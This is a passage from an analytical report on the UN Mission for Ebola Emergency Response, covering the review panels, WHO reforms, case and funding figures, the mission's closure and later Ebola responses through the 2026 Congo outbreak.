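| Interim Assessment Panel, July 2015 | WHO's Director-General, at the request of its Executive Board | Six, chaired by Barbara Stocking, former head of Oxfam GB | Three meetings in Geneva, visits to the three countries, interviews, confidential WHO documents |
| Moon and colleagues, November 2015 | Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 19, chaired by Peter Piot, one of the discoverers of the Ebola virus | Joint review of the worldwide response by academics, think tanks and civil society |
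| High-level Panel, February 2016 | Ban | Six, chaired by Jakaya Kikwete of Tanzania | Consultations, commissioned research and study of earlier reviews |

Only the Interim Assessment Panel explicitly advised against repeating the mission. It credited Ban with winning political support, money and military help, and agreed that highly visible action was essential by September 2014. But it judged UNMEER less successful in the affected countries, where people called the mission unwieldy and said it took two critical months to set up. The panel also criticised UNMEER for bypassing the clusters, and suggested that the mission might have been unnecessary if WHO had brought in the wider humanitarian system in the spring or summer.

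In the body of its report, the panel said it would "strongly recommend against" a UN mission for future emergencies with health consequences, while in its formal recommendation it said it would not recommend "a full United Nations mission". Both statements are limited to health emergencies. If such a crisis needed more political attention, the panel wanted the Secretary-General to consider appointing a special representative or envoy. An operational coordinator based in the region could work under that person, with clusters in each country. In effect, the panel wanted to keep a post like Nabarro's and replace the mission with something much smaller.

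The panel's model for the regional office was a coordination centre that 11 countries had asked for and that closed when UNMEER opened. The panel reported that partners lent the centre staff and that it cost less than the mission. This is weak evidence that such an office could replace a mission, because the centre existed for only about two months, while the epidemic was growing rapidly, and the panel gave no figures for what it achieved.

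The panel had good access. It interviewed Banbury and Nabarro by video, met a director from OCHA, and saw internal WHO papers under non-disclosure agreements. However, Chan had appointed it to review an organisation she ran, and its advice to rebuild WHO and avoid further missions suited WHO. Stocking's background in a large humanitarian charity may also have made her more sympathetic to the clusters. Still, the panel criticised WHO's leaders so bluntly that it is hard to dismiss as friendly. It finished its report in the month that UNMEER closed, so it couldn't judge the mission's full record.

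Moon and colleagues complained that UNMEER had blurred responsibility, but their recommendations on outbreak response neither proposed another mission nor ruled one out. They concentrated on WHO, which they found unable to fulfil its responsibility to respond to outbreaks that overwhelm a country and to alert the world. They wanted a dedicated outbreak centre at WHO with a protected budget and its own board, and a standing committee, shielded from political pressure, with the power to declare emergencies. They also proposed an independent UN commission to assess worldwide responses. Neither WHO nor Ban had commissioned their work, so they had less reason to protect either.

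The High-level Panel wrote that its report should not be read as a critique of the Ebola response. The panel described UNMEER as Ban's response to delays caused by WHO's weak capacity and confusion over who was in charge. According to Lupel and Snyder, the panel also recorded the view that the clusters could not have provided the necessary command.

In its preface, the High-level Panel did not rule out another special body. It wanted WHO to become the single global leader on health, with a new emergency centre that had real command and control, and warned that this might be the last chance to fix the organisation. If WHO failed again, the Panel wrote, the UN might have to consider "alternate United Nations institutional response mechanisms". That could equally mean a mission like UNMEER, a permanent agency or giving the job to another UN body.

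All three panels wanted to rebuild WHO, but they didn't reach that conclusion independently. Stocking briefed the High-level Panel at its first meeting, and the High-level Panel studied the earlier reviews in depth. Julio Frenk, a member of Stocking's panel, was dean of Harvard's school of public health, and a Harvard institute had helped convene the *Lancet* group.

Ban's lessons-learned exercise was more favourable to the mission. It found support for a streamlined version with immediate money, strong leadership, logistics and a much lighter structure built on existing humanitarian arrangements. Like the Interim Assessment Panel's proposal, this version involves a senior political leader and greater use of the clusters. The two differ mainly over whether that leader should also have a mission with its own money and vehicles.

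### Whether the UN should have repaired WHO instead

The case for UNMEER begins with WHO's weakness in September 2014. Even the Interim Assessment Panel, the mission's sternest critic among the three, found that WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture for a full emergency response. Changing that culture would have taken years, and Ban needed a response within weeks. He could also draw on resources WHO lacked, including peacekeepers' vehicles, standby aircraft and the UN's assessed budget.

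This shows that WHO needed help quickly, but not that the help had to come from a new body above it. Ban could have appointed an envoy to raise money and lent WHO the aircraft and vehicles, which is close to what WHO had been asking for. But WHO might not have used them well, because its own large-scale responses were weakest in coordination and crisis leadership.

The Interim Assessment Panel considered a permanent new health-emergency agency and rejected it for two reasons. One was time and cost: such agencies typically take one to two years to set up, with at least $100 million in start-up costs and another $100 million a year in overheads. This doesn't count against a temporary mission like UNMEER, which the UN authorised in days. The panel's other reason does apply to UNMEER. Any new body would still have to rely on WHO for medical expertise, so the two would have to spend time coordinating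 with each other, as the trouble over the deputy's post showed. (There is no comparable agency for AI, so this objection would carry less weight there.)

Critics could object that a special mission lets governments postpone fixing WHO. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* raises the related worry that UNMEER might become the precedent for a new system of governing cross-border outbreaks and sideline the International Health Regulations.

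The governments' spending decisions give this objection some support. In December 2014 the Fifth Committee backed more than $100 million in assessed money for UNMEER. Five months later, the World Health Assembly declined the 5% increase in WHO's assessed contributions that Chan had first proposed. Much the same governments sit in both bodies, and they were willing to fund a temporary mission but not a modest permanent increase for the agency whose weakness had made the mission necessary.

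But the timing doesn't suggest that UNMEER caused the delay. WHO's Executive Board ordered its review in January 2015, while the mission was still running. Governments had also neglected earlier advice when they had no mission to rely on. *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a comparison of post-Ebola reports, notes that a review committee warned in 2011, after the H1N1 pandemic, that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. Most of that committee's recommendations had still not been carried out when Ebola struck.

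The objection is stronger as a warning about the future. If governments come to expect an emergency mission whenever WHO struggles, they have less reason to fund WHO between crises. The High-level Panel tried to use the same possibility as a threat, warning that WHO would face alternative bodies if it didn't reform. It is hard to know whether the prospect of such missions would do more to reduce funding or to encourage reform, because the UN has tried this kind of mission for a health emergency only once.

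### WHO's emergency reforms

In May 2015 the World Health Assembly agreed to create a contingency fund for outbreaks, with a target of $100 million. The Director-General could spend it at her discretion, so WHO would no longer have to wait for donors before starting work. But the fund depended entirely on voluntary contributions, so WHO still had to raise the money before an emergency, with no guarantee of getting it.

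The Interim Assessment Panel wanted much larger changes inside WHO. It proposed merging the separate outbreak and humanitarian departments into one centre, overseen by an independent board. The regional emergency team would normally answer to the regional director, but in the worst emergencies both it and the head of operations in the country would report directly to the centre's head. WHO had a command problem like UNMEER's, because headquarters, regional offices and country offices each had a claim to make decisions.

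The panel recommended that WHO set up standing agreements with bodies such as the World Food Programme, which could supply transport and purchasing, rather than acquire its own aircraft and trucks. If those agreements worked, a future Secretary-General would have less need for a separate mission to provide logistics.

WHO welcomed the report and passed the idea of an intermediate alert to a committee reviewing the International Health Regulations. *WHO steps up its role in health emergencies* (2015), a December interview with Nabarro in WHO's own journal, described the organisation as on the brink of being fully equipped to respond to emergencies. By 2017 WHO had a Health Emergencies Programme and an independent committee to oversee and advise it. The two resembled the centre and board the panel had proposed, although a committee that oversees and advises is weaker than the governing board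 Moon and colleagues wanted.

According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, a later review judged that the COVID-19 outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared one. The reviewers considered this a serious delay, but in 2014 the delay had lasted months. The shorter delay is some evidence that WHO had improved, though a fast-spreading respiratory disease is also harder to overlook than a few fatal cases of diarrhoea in a Guinean village.

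Money and political commitment remained the weaker part of the reform. WHO (2022) was still proposing to expand the contingency fund seven years after governments had agreed to create it. The Independent Panel's *A road map for a world protected from pandemic threats* (2023) counted 16 reviews of preparedness and emergency response between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, and called governments' response to them patchy and limited. In 2025 the World Health Assembly reached a Pandemic Agreement. The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) credits the agreement with turning earlier political promises into more definite roles.

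## Effect: how much the mission contributed to ending the epidemic

Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone reported a combined 124 new confirmed cases of Ebola in the week to 1 February 2015, according to the UN's *Letter dated 10 February 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015). In the last week of November they had reported 657. UNMEER's supporters can cite this fall to argue that the mission met its targets, that the international response as a whole worked, or that the mission caused the decline. These claims need separate evidence, because a mission can meet its targets while an epidemic fades for other reasons, and a response can succeed even if the body coordinating it adds little.

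### The 30-60-90-day plan

WHO, Nabarro, the three governments and the Global Ebola Response Coalition adopted the plan on 10 October 2014. Its deadlines were counted from about 1 October, when UNMEER had just reached the region.

| Deadline | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | Improve logistical capacity | Met |
| 60 days (1 December 2014) | Isolate 70% of patients and make 70% of burials safe | Met, except for isolation in four districts of Sierra Leone |
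| 90 days (1 January 2015) | Isolate all patients and make all burials safe | Missed, although there were enough beds and burial teams in total |

Other organisations did most of the isolating and burying, so these targets measure the whole response at least as much as the mission. Lupel and Snyder still consider the plan a useful benchmark for UNMEER and conclude that it achieved most of the targets. By their figures, responders were isolating 28% of patients on 31 October and more than 70% a month later, outside the four districts.

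Banbury hadn't expected this. In late November he said the response would "almost certainly fall short" of the 60-day target, according to Public Finance Focus' *UN warns Ebola treatment target will be missed*. The United Nations lists only a 30-day progress report in November and a 90-day report in January, so Ban gave the 60-day results six weeks late.

Banbury may have been right. The target was a share of patients, but Ban reported the result by country and district and gave no figure for the whole region. The four districts that missed the target included the capital and had some of the highest transmission. Sierra Leone had 537 of the region's 657 new cases in the last week of November. Even if Guinea and Liberia had isolated every patient, Sierra Leone would have had to isolate at least 63% of its own for the region to reach 70%.

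The burial figures also overstate the results. Lupel and Snyder write that by 1 December about 95% of victims in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and 88% in Guinea, were being buried safely within 24 hours. But the United Nations published these figures as estimates for the end of December, when the target was 100%. They also cover only reported deaths, so they leave out secret burials. Ban acknowledged, too, that some households washed the body before calling the burial team.

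At the 90-day mark, Ban reported that each country had enough beds to isolate all its patients, but he did not say what share of patients responders were isolating. He conceded that some patients were still going without treatment. At a January meeting, the Global Ebola Response Coalition identified two reasons: beds and burial teams were too unevenly spread, and some people still avoided treatment units or held unsafe funerals.

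The number of beds per patient can overstate the response's progress because it rises whenever the number of patients falls. In Guinea it rose from 2.1 to 13.0 in January, mostly because there were fewer patients, while the number of beds grew by only 36%, from 265 to 360. The share of patients in isolation can also rise when cases fall, so the decline in cases may have been a cause as well as a result of the response meeting its targets.

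The plan was also narrow. The Boston Consulting Group, which had advised WHO on it, later concluded that the response had been too "virus centric". The targets didn't cover public trust in the responders or deaths from other diseases. At the end of December, fewer than 45% of Liberia's public health facilities were working.

### The number of treatment beds

Lupel and Snyder write that the response had set up 37 Ebola treatment units with 18,211 beds by 1 December. They cite Ban's letter of 12 January (A/69/720), in which he listed 265 beds in 5 units in Guinea, 660 in 13 units in Liberia and 896 in 19 units in Sierra Leone at the end of December. That makes 37 units but only 1,821 beds, so 18,211 probably has an extra 1 on the end.

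The higher number is implausible anyway, because it would mean an average of 492 beds per unit instead of 49, and nearly one bed for every case reported since the epidemic began. In his February letter, Ban gave different figures for 1 January, with 546 beds in Liberia and 1,046 in Sierra Leone, but these change the regional total only to 1,857. Community care centres, which both totals exclude, had another 394 beds.

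### When cases peaked

| Country | Highest weekly count in the UN's reports | Timing relative to Banbury's arrival on 29 September | Week to 1 February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberia | More than 450, in mid-September | About two weeks before | 5 |
| Sierra Leone | 537, in the last week of November | Eight to nine weeks after | 80 |
| Guinea | 156, in the week to 24 December | Twelve weeks after | 39 |

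The mission can't have caused the turn in Liberia, because Liberia's count peaked in September, before Banbury landed in Accra. Ban's letters date the decline from mid-November, but it probably began earlier. Guinea and Liberia together had only 120 new confirmed cases in the last week of November, so Liberia's count had fallen by at least 73% in about ten weeks. This comparison is rough, since the September count may include suspected cases. Ban's February letter also gives that count as more than 350, but even from 350 the fall was at least 66%.

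Lofa county, once the centre of Liberia's epidemic, had reported no cases for eight weeks by the end of December, so responders and residents there had probably stopped most transmission in October, while UNMEER was still opening its offices.

Across the region, the number of new cases each week had stopped growing by the beginning of October. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, so many of the people who fell ill in early October had caught the virus in September. Most of what stopped the growth therefore happened before the mission had people in the field.

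In Guinea, the weekly case count peaked almost three months after the mission arrived in the region. This doesn't prove that UNMEER failed there, because a local outbreak in one prefecture accounted for 54 of that week's cases, and Guinea's count had been fluctuating since September. The figures are also unreliable, as UN officials gave Guinea's count for roughly the last week of December as 144, 114 and 102 on different occasions.

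If UNMEER directly shortened the epidemic anywhere, it was probably in Sierra Leone, where the decline in cases best fits the mission's timetable. The Western Area Surge began there on 17 December, and the weekly count of new cases fell from 337 in the last week of December to 80 by 1 February. Ould Cheikh Ahmed told the General Assembly that UNMEER's intervention had allowed responders to add 200 treatment beds within days. That was about a third of the 620 beds in the area at the end of the month. But the government and its partners ran the operation, so UNMEER deserves only part of the credit.

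Mali had only eight cases, so its timeline is easier to follow. UNMEER opened its office there on 26 November. Health workers finished the 21-day watch over the last known contacts on 15 December, so the final exposures were around 24 November, two days before the office opened. The mission may have helped earlier by sending equipment, but the outbreak was nearly contained by the time the office opened, and Ban gave much of the credit to preparations that Mali's government had begun in May.

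### What reduced transmission

Safe burials don't explain the pattern of cases well. At the end of December the United Nations estimated that 88% of reported bodies in Guinea were receiving a safe burial, yet the country had just recorded its highest weekly case count. Some of those patients had caught the virus weeks earlier, when burials may have been less safe.

The 88% may also be too high because it leaves out secret burials. If families hid a fifth of all deaths, for example, the true share of safe burials would have been about 70%. Some concealment is likely, since the number of Guinean prefectures where communities resisted responders rose from 16 in October to 22 by the end of December.

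Liberia and Sierra Leone had the same estimated share of safe burials at the end of December, about 95%. But Liberia had 31 new confirmed cases in the last week of the month and Sierra Leone had 337, so burial practice at that point doesn't explain why Liberia had so many fewer new cases.

Contact tracing doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the decline in Sierra Leone. In late January only 21% of its new cases were on lists of known contacts, compared with 54% in Guinea and 100% in Liberia, yet Sierra Leone's weekly count of new cases had fallen by about three-quarters in a month. Isolating patients is a more likely cause there, because the number of treatment beds had almost doubled in December. In Liberia, patients occupied only about 12% of treatment beds by late December, so any large effect of new beds must have come earlier.

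Many of those involved thought changes in behaviour mattered most. In November, UNMEER (2014) quoted Peter Salama, UNICEF's global Ebola coordinator, who cited data from several sources in attributing progress in parts of Liberia to communities adopting safer burials and early isolation. Lupel and Snyder cite scholars who think community action may have been decisive, among them Paul Richards, whose 2016 book is about how local knowledge helped end the epidemic.

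UNICEF led the work with communities, so Salama had some interest in crediting them. Ban and Ould Cheikh Ahmed had less, and had every reason to credit the UN, but both attributed much of the progress to the affected communities, who had stopped practices such as washing the dead. Saying otherwise would have been undiplomatic, but the early fall in cases in Liberia supports their view.

Outside help also mattered, alongside the communities' own efforts. By the end of December, more than 100,000 teachers, religious leaders, chiefs and village committee members had received training on Ebola. Some of the change in behaviour therefore resulted from the response, though more from the work of UNICEF and the governments than from UNMEER's. Nobody can divide the credit precisely with the data available. Ban wrote in January that responders needed more accurate data to judge how well their measures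 worked.

### The projection of 1.4 million cases

In September, the US disease-control agency projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by mid-January, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. Comparing the outcome with that projection may be a misleading way to measure success. Ould Cheikh Ahmed made a similar comparison in his January statement, saying the global response had prevented "credible projections" of up to 10,000 cases a week by December from coming true.

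The agency's estimate assumed that responders did nothing more and people didn't change their behaviour. To go from the 5,335 cases reported by mid-September to 550,000 by mid-January, the total would have had to double almost seven times, or about once every 18 days for four months. Epidemics rarely grow that fast for so long, because frightened people start to avoid the sick and the dead whether or not the UN sends a mission.

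By 1 February, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,500 cases. The difference between that total and the projected 550,000 reflects both the work of everyone who fought the epidemic and any error in the projection, so no one can take sole credit for it.

The 1.4 million figure is an even worse baseline because it includes unreported cases, which the official count of 19,500 leaves out. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates the gap. The agency multiplied reported cases by about 2.5 to account for unreported ones, and the same correction would raise the official count to about 50,000.

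The projection was more useful as a warning, and it may have alarmed governments enough to help prevent the outcome it described. Ban claimed far less for the response than the projection would have allowed. He wrote that it had saved "hundreds of lives" through earlier and better treatment and had prevented higher rates of transmission, but he did not estimate how many infections it had prevented.

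### The other contributors

By the end of 2014, 176 organisations were running emergency programmes in the three countries. Médecins Sans Frontières alone had treated more than 4,800 confirmed patients by early February, equal to about a fifth of all reported cases. It was running more than 650 beds, compared with about 2,050 in all the region's treatment units. It had also been there since the spring, so it has a much stronger claim than UNMEER to have influenced the early course of the epidemic.

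The Red Cross federation supplied 54 of the 90 safe-burial teams working in Sierra Leone at the end of January. The African Union had sent more than 800 health workers by then, and its staff ran treatment units in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Cuba and other countries sent medical teams, and Lupel and Snyder list Cuba, Britain and the United States as governments that played major roles.

American forces supported the response in Liberia, British forces in Sierra Leone and French forces in Guinea. Some of this support came late. By 13 November, the US military had dropped its plan to send the full 4,000 troops to Liberia, according to UNMEER (2014), and France was still preparing two treatment units in Guinea that were due to open in January. The US military build-up is therefore also a poor explanation for the early decline in Liberia's cases, although American money and civilian experts may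 have helped sooner.

The three governments ran the national response centres through which most of these organisations worked. Chan told the Security Council in 2015 that unwavering leadership, especially in the three countries, had made a "night-and-day" difference (UN, 2015). She was being tactful to member states, but governments did decide on quarantines, appoint coordinators and ask religious leaders to promote safe burial.

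UNMEER's coordination and logistics could have made other organisations more effective, but this effect is very hard to measure because it appears only in those organisations' results. Lupel and Snyder also say that UNMEER's own contribution is difficult to isolate, because the mission arrived just as the global response was surging.

### Whether the launch released the money

Lupel and Snyder consider the effect of UNMEER's launch on donors one of the mission's most important contributions. They compare the $155 million delivered by September 2014 with the $5.1 billion received by January 2015, of which 49% had been disbursed.

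The two amounts aren't equivalent. If donors had disbursed only 49% of the $5.1 billion, they had paid out about $2.5 billion, which matches the total Ould Cheikh Ahmed gave the Assembly on 20 January. On that basis, funding rose about 16-fold, not 33-fold. The $5.1 billion figure comes from the UN Office of the Special Envoy on Ebola's *Resources for Results III* (2015), which covers recovery and stability as well as the emergency response.

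Several other totals were in circulation:

| Date | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2014 | $155 million | Money delivered |
| 31 December 2014 | $2.89 billion | Pledges to the Ebola response |
| January 2015 | $1.16 billion | Money received, committed or pledged towards the UN's $1.5 billion statement of needs |
| January 2015 | $5.1 billion | Emergency, bilateral and recovery funding, 49% of it disbursed |
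| July 2015 | About $5 billion | Pledges for recovery |

The July total comes from a conference where donors announced $3.4 billion in new funds, according to the UN (2015). It measures something different from January's $5.1 billion, and the two totals are close by coincidence.

The $2.89 billion comes from a study by Karen Grépin of New York University, published in *The BMJ*. News reports of the study disagree about how much of it had been paid by the end of December. *Only a third of Ebola aid pledges delivered* (Medical Xpress, 2015) gives about a third, but *Only two-thirds of donations to Ebola crisis have reached affected countries* (Medical Xpress, 2015) gives two-thirds, or $1.9 billion. Two-thirds is much more likely. The United States alone had paid $855 million, so if only a third had arrived, all other donors together would have paid about $108 million. The UN's trust fund disbursed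 almost that much in November and December.

Even careful totals of donations are approximate. ONE, a campaigning organisation that tracked the donations, found that four tracking systems gave amounts for Germany that varied by almost $100 million. China included about $30 million of supplies in its monetary pledges, and the United States and Britain included military costs.

Funding rose enormously after September. The evidence that UNMEER helped comes mainly from the lessons-learned exercise, in which the United Nations concluded that setting up the mission had played a "catalytic role". Staff of several UN bodies said the momentum had made it easier for them to raise money. They were in a position to know whether fundraising had become easier, but not what donors would have done without the mission. Interviews with finance ministries would have been better evidence.

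Several other events could explain the rise in funding. WHO had already declared an international emergency and sharply raised its estimate of its needs. The American projection appeared in the same month as the UN votes. The United States and Britain had announced large commitments before the Security Council met, and in the autumn the virus reached the United States and Spain, which made it a domestic issue in rich countries. Cases were still rising when the UN acted, so donations would probably have grown anyway. UNMEER's launch may well have led donors to give some of the money sooner, but the funding totals alone can't show how much.

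### The trust fund

The Ebola Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund let donors pay into a common pool instead of choosing an agency or project. Nabarro managed it, and the head of mission sat on its advisory committee. In its report on the fund's first four months, the UN lists WHO, UNICEF, the World Food Programme and the UN Development Programme among the recipients. The largest payment by the end of December was $34 million for World Food Programme logistics. Other payments supported disease surveillance in all three countries, ten community care centres in Guinea and Sierra Leone's national response centre.

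National officials said in the lessons-learned exercise that the fund was useful for filling critical gaps quickly. But it was small, with $141 million in pledges and deposits at the end of 2014, when Ban wanted $500 million before March 2015. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) puts the fund's total contributions at $166.4 million. Even if UNMEER's launch persuaded governments to give more, they sent most of the money elsewhere.

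Most of the money also came too late to stop the epidemic's growth, which had ended by early October. The money was more useful in the long period that followed, when responders had to find the remaining chains of infection in scattered districts. More than 8,400 of the epidemic's reported cases came after December. If the launch did speed up donations, it probably saved lives mainly by helping to prevent even more cases in that later period.

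## A temporary mission: its closure and the UN's choices in later emergencies

UNMEER closed on 31 July 2015, before the region had reached zero cases. Ban had allowed for this in his founding letter. He gave the mission a single objective, to stem the crisis, and promised to disband it once Ebola no longer posed "a grave threat to the people of the infected countries".

He put no number on that condition and didn't say who would judge it. Because the condition was vague, he could close the mission while cases continued, but a less disciplined successor could just as easily have kept it open. WHO applied a different test and kept its international emergency in force for another eight months. Funding also limited how long the mission could run, since in December 2014 the governments had authorised spending only until the following June.

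### Planning the exit

The UN's policy on closing missions, in place since 2013, recommends early planning. Malcorra, Ban's chief of staff, led a retreat in Accra in February 2015 to settle the timetable, principles and benchmarks for UNMEER's closure. On 10 February Ban told the General Assembly that the mission would gradually hand over its work, staff and equipment to the UN agencies in each country. The pace would depend on how many cases a country still had and how much the agencies there could take on.

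People working in the affected countries resisted the plan at first. According to the United Nations, they feared that the withdrawal would wrongly suggest the outbreak was over and make it harder to raise money. Ban's office discussed this risk with Chan, Nabarro, the heads of UN agencies and the leaders of the three countries, and Nabarro prepared separate messages for different audiences.

In its lessons-learned report, the United Nations attributed the resistance partly to a UN culture that isn't used to planning exits. That is a little unfair to the people who objected, because new cases in the region had only just fallen to 124 a week, and an Ebola outbreak can grow again from a handful of cases. Some interviewees said that earlier and more frequent explanations would have helped.

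Events mostly supported the decision to close the mission. Small flare-ups linked to virus that persisted in survivors followed in all three countries, but responders contained each one quickly. Donors were also still interested in July, when they announced $3.4 billion in new money for recovery. But the UN had kept a large Ebola operation in place, so this outcome doesn't show that it could safely have withdrawn.

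On 1 August, oversight of that operation passed to the WHO-led Inter-agency Collaboration on Ebola. The Ebola Crisis Managers stayed on for a limited period to concentrate on ending transmission, while the UN's resident coordinators led recovery. The heads of the UN agencies had agreed on this unanimously in meetings in June and July, after a workshop in Dakar in May, and Ban discussed it with the three presidents. The closure was therefore less abrupt than it looks, since the UN gave up the regional head and the separate mission but kept the part its agencies valued most.

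### What happened to the equipment

The UN finished winding up the mission's property on 31 August 2015, on schedule. The work was complicated because UNMEER had equipment in five countries. The United Nations gave this breakdown of where the assets went:

| Recipient | Items | Purchase value | Value after depreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other UN missions | 2,308 | $9.2 million | $5.9 million |
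| Other parts of the UN Secretariat | 32 | $0.2 million | Under $0.01 million |
| UN agencies, funds and programmes | 37 | $1.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Governments and non-governmental organisations | 871 | $10.1 million | $2.2 million |

The equipment donated to governments and charities had cost the most but had lost 78% of its value, compared with 36% for the equipment sent to other UN missions. This is probably partly because the donations included many vehicles, which wear out on bad roads, while most of what the mission still held at the end was communications and computer equipment.

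The UN donated 359 of its used vehicles in all, and UNMEER oversaw the donation of another 810 items that donors had supplied. Other missions paid $2.3 million for surplus armoured vehicles and communications equipment, which they took before the end of June. This was a sensible way to recover some of the cost, since the affected countries' health systems had little use for armoured vehicles.

### The official verdict

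The United Nations concluded in its lessons-learned report that the concept of UNMEER had been "validated", although the mission's structure could have been better. It found support for a lighter version that kept the rapid funding, strong leadership and logistics but built on existing humanitarian arrangements and organisations already in the country.

The report's endorsement is fairly qualified. It also records the view that the UN could have got the command structure it needed in 2014 while relying much more on existing bodies, and it warns that those bodies can sometimes react faster than a new one if they are activated in time. On that reasoning, a future Secretary-General should first ask whether the existing bodies have failed or just haven't been activated.

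The report is much better on what a second mission should look like than on when to create one. It calls the question of whether to create one "pivotal" but answers mostly with a design, and gives no threshold, such as a number of cases or a period without progress. It also leaves open whether one body should try to oversee a whole region while staying close to conditions in each district, which UNMEER had found difficult.

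Ban began to make the mission's special measures permanent. He was preparing a standing set that would take effect whenever the UN certified a crisis, so that a future mission wouldn't have to request its own. His staff said these measures would not solve every problem.

### Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018–2020

The first serious test of the precedent came in August 2018, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province where armed groups were fighting. The UN did not create another mission for the outbreak, which caused 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths before it ended in June 2020.

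The health ministry and WHO led the response. In October 2018 the Security Council adopted resolution 2439, which condemned attacks on responders and demanded safe access for them. But the UN already had a large peacekeeping mission, MONUSCO, in the area, and the Council did not set up a new body for Ebola.

By May 2019 the outbreak was growing and armed men were attacking treatment centres. The UN then appointed David Gressly, MONUSCO's deputy head, as Emergency Ebola Response Coordinator. He dealt mainly with security, logistics and political obstacles, while WHO continued to lead the health response. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee also activated a System-Wide Scale-Up, the classification that had replaced level three in 2018. WHO declared an international emergency that July, after its expert committee had met three times without recommending one.

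So the UN chose a coordinator with a specific job and used the humanitarian system it had bypassed in 2014. The outbreak ended after almost two years, but responders had an effective vaccine that they had lacked in West Africa, so it is hard to say whether a mission would have done better.

### COVID-19 and the Emergency Platform

In 2020 the UN again did not create a special mission, this time for COVID-19. WHO led on health, and a crisis management team brought together the heads of other UN bodies. OCHA ran a global humanitarian appeal, while the UN's resident coordinators handled the economic and social response in each country. UNMEER would have been a poor model for COVID-19 because it worked by concentrating people and equipment from elsewhere in three countries, and a pandemic leaves no unaffected countries to draw them from.

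António Guterres, who succeeded Ban as Secretary-General in 2017, thought the world had still improvised too much. He proposed an Emergency Platform in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the UN's future, and set out the details in a policy brief in March 2023. The platform would have been a set of procedures agreed in advance rather than a standing body. The Secretary-General could activate it when a shock affected many countries and many parts of life at once. He would consult governments and then convene states, UN bodies, development banks, companies and charities for a limited period.

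The proposal addressed a weakness of the 2014 response, when nobody was responsible for deciding that Ebola had become more than the health agency could handle. Like UNMEER, it was meant to be temporary. But it was about convening people, whereas most of UNMEER's early advantages came from the money, aircraft and vehicles it controlled.

Some governments worried that the Secretary-General would gain power at the expense of the UN's member-state bodies. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, kept the Platform's goal but did not name the Platform. Under Action 54, member states asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with them. A Secretary-General can still use that authority to convene people, much as Ban did, but without the agreed procedure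 that Guterres wanted. Nobody appears to have activated anything like the Platform since.

### The 2026 outbreak

On 15 May 2026 the DRC declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, an Ebola species with no approved vaccine or specific treatment. It became the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. On 17 November WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in 67 health zones across eight provinces. The outbreak had over three times as many cases as the 2018–2020 outbreak and nearly two-fifths as many as the West African epidemic.

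Nearly all the cases have been in the DRC, but the virus has reached other countries. WHO declared neighbouring Uganda free of the outbreak in late August. In October, Kenya reported infections linked to a traveller who had come from the DRC through Uganda, and Nigeria reported an imported case. These details come from an allAfrica article (2026) by Olayinka Stephen Ilesanmi, an epidemiologist who worked in Sierra Leone during the earlier epidemic.

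WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, two days after the DRC's announcement. The other steps also came much faster than before:

| Days after the public announcement of the outbreak | West Africa, 2014 | DRC, 2018–2020 | DRC, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO declares an international emergency | 138 | 350 | 2 |
| Inter-Agency Standing Committee activates its highest classification | Never | About 300 | 25 |
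| UN names an Ebola coordinator | 142 | About 295 | About 35 |
| UN establishes a special mission | 180 | None | None |

The two-day figure makes the response look faster than it was, though. In *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), Mukesh Kapila, a columnist for Health Policy Watch, traces the first warning to April, when four health workers died within four days in the gold-mining town of Mongbwalu. An alert reached WHO in Geneva on 5 May, twelve days before the declaration. Kapila thinks the deaths should have caused alarm at once, because the common diseases that resemble Ebola mostly kill patients, not the staff who treat them.

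The delay also had a technical cause. A WHO official explained in KBC's *DRC Ebola outbreak* that laboratory staff in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, had tested for the Zaire species and got negative results. Only tests in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo. By the time the authorities confirmed the first cases, there were hundreds of suspected infections. WHO's leaders had become much quicker to declare an emergency once they had a laboratory result, but getting that result was still slow.

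### Julien Harneis's role and powers

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee activated a System-Wide Scale-Up on 9 June. Ten days later, Europa Press' *La ONU nombra un coordinador para la respuesta frente al brote* reported that the UN had chosen Julien Harneis, its humanitarian coordinator in Yemen, as Senior Ebola Coordinator. Tom Fletcher, the head of OCHA, appointed him after consulting Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General. By then the DRC had 896 confirmed cases, according to UN News' *DR Congo* (2026).

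The UN gave Harneis three jobs: strengthening coordination, dealing with operational problems, and helping aid arrive as fast as possible. None of them includes authority to give orders to WHO, other UN agencies or charities. He also isn't the senior humanitarian official in the country. In a September briefing, Fletcher described a single coordinated response led by Damien Mama, the Humanitarian Coordinator (*'Time Is Not On Our Side,' UN Relief Chief Warns*, 2026).

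Harneis therefore has a weaker position than Banbury, who reported directly to the Secretary-General and had his own staff, aircraft and budget. But Harneis started better off in one respect, because WHO had consented publicly and in writing. The Tribune's *WHO endorses appointment of Ebola coordinator in DRC as it battles outbreak* (2026) reports that Tedros and Fletcher signed a joint letter endorsing him.

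Reports differ on whether he is based in Bunia or Kinshasa. At a press conference in Geneva in September, he said he was about to return to Bunia, near where the outbreak began. Critics of UNMEER's headquarters in Accra had wanted the person in charge to be that close to the outbreak.

### What the Security Council and the General Assembly did

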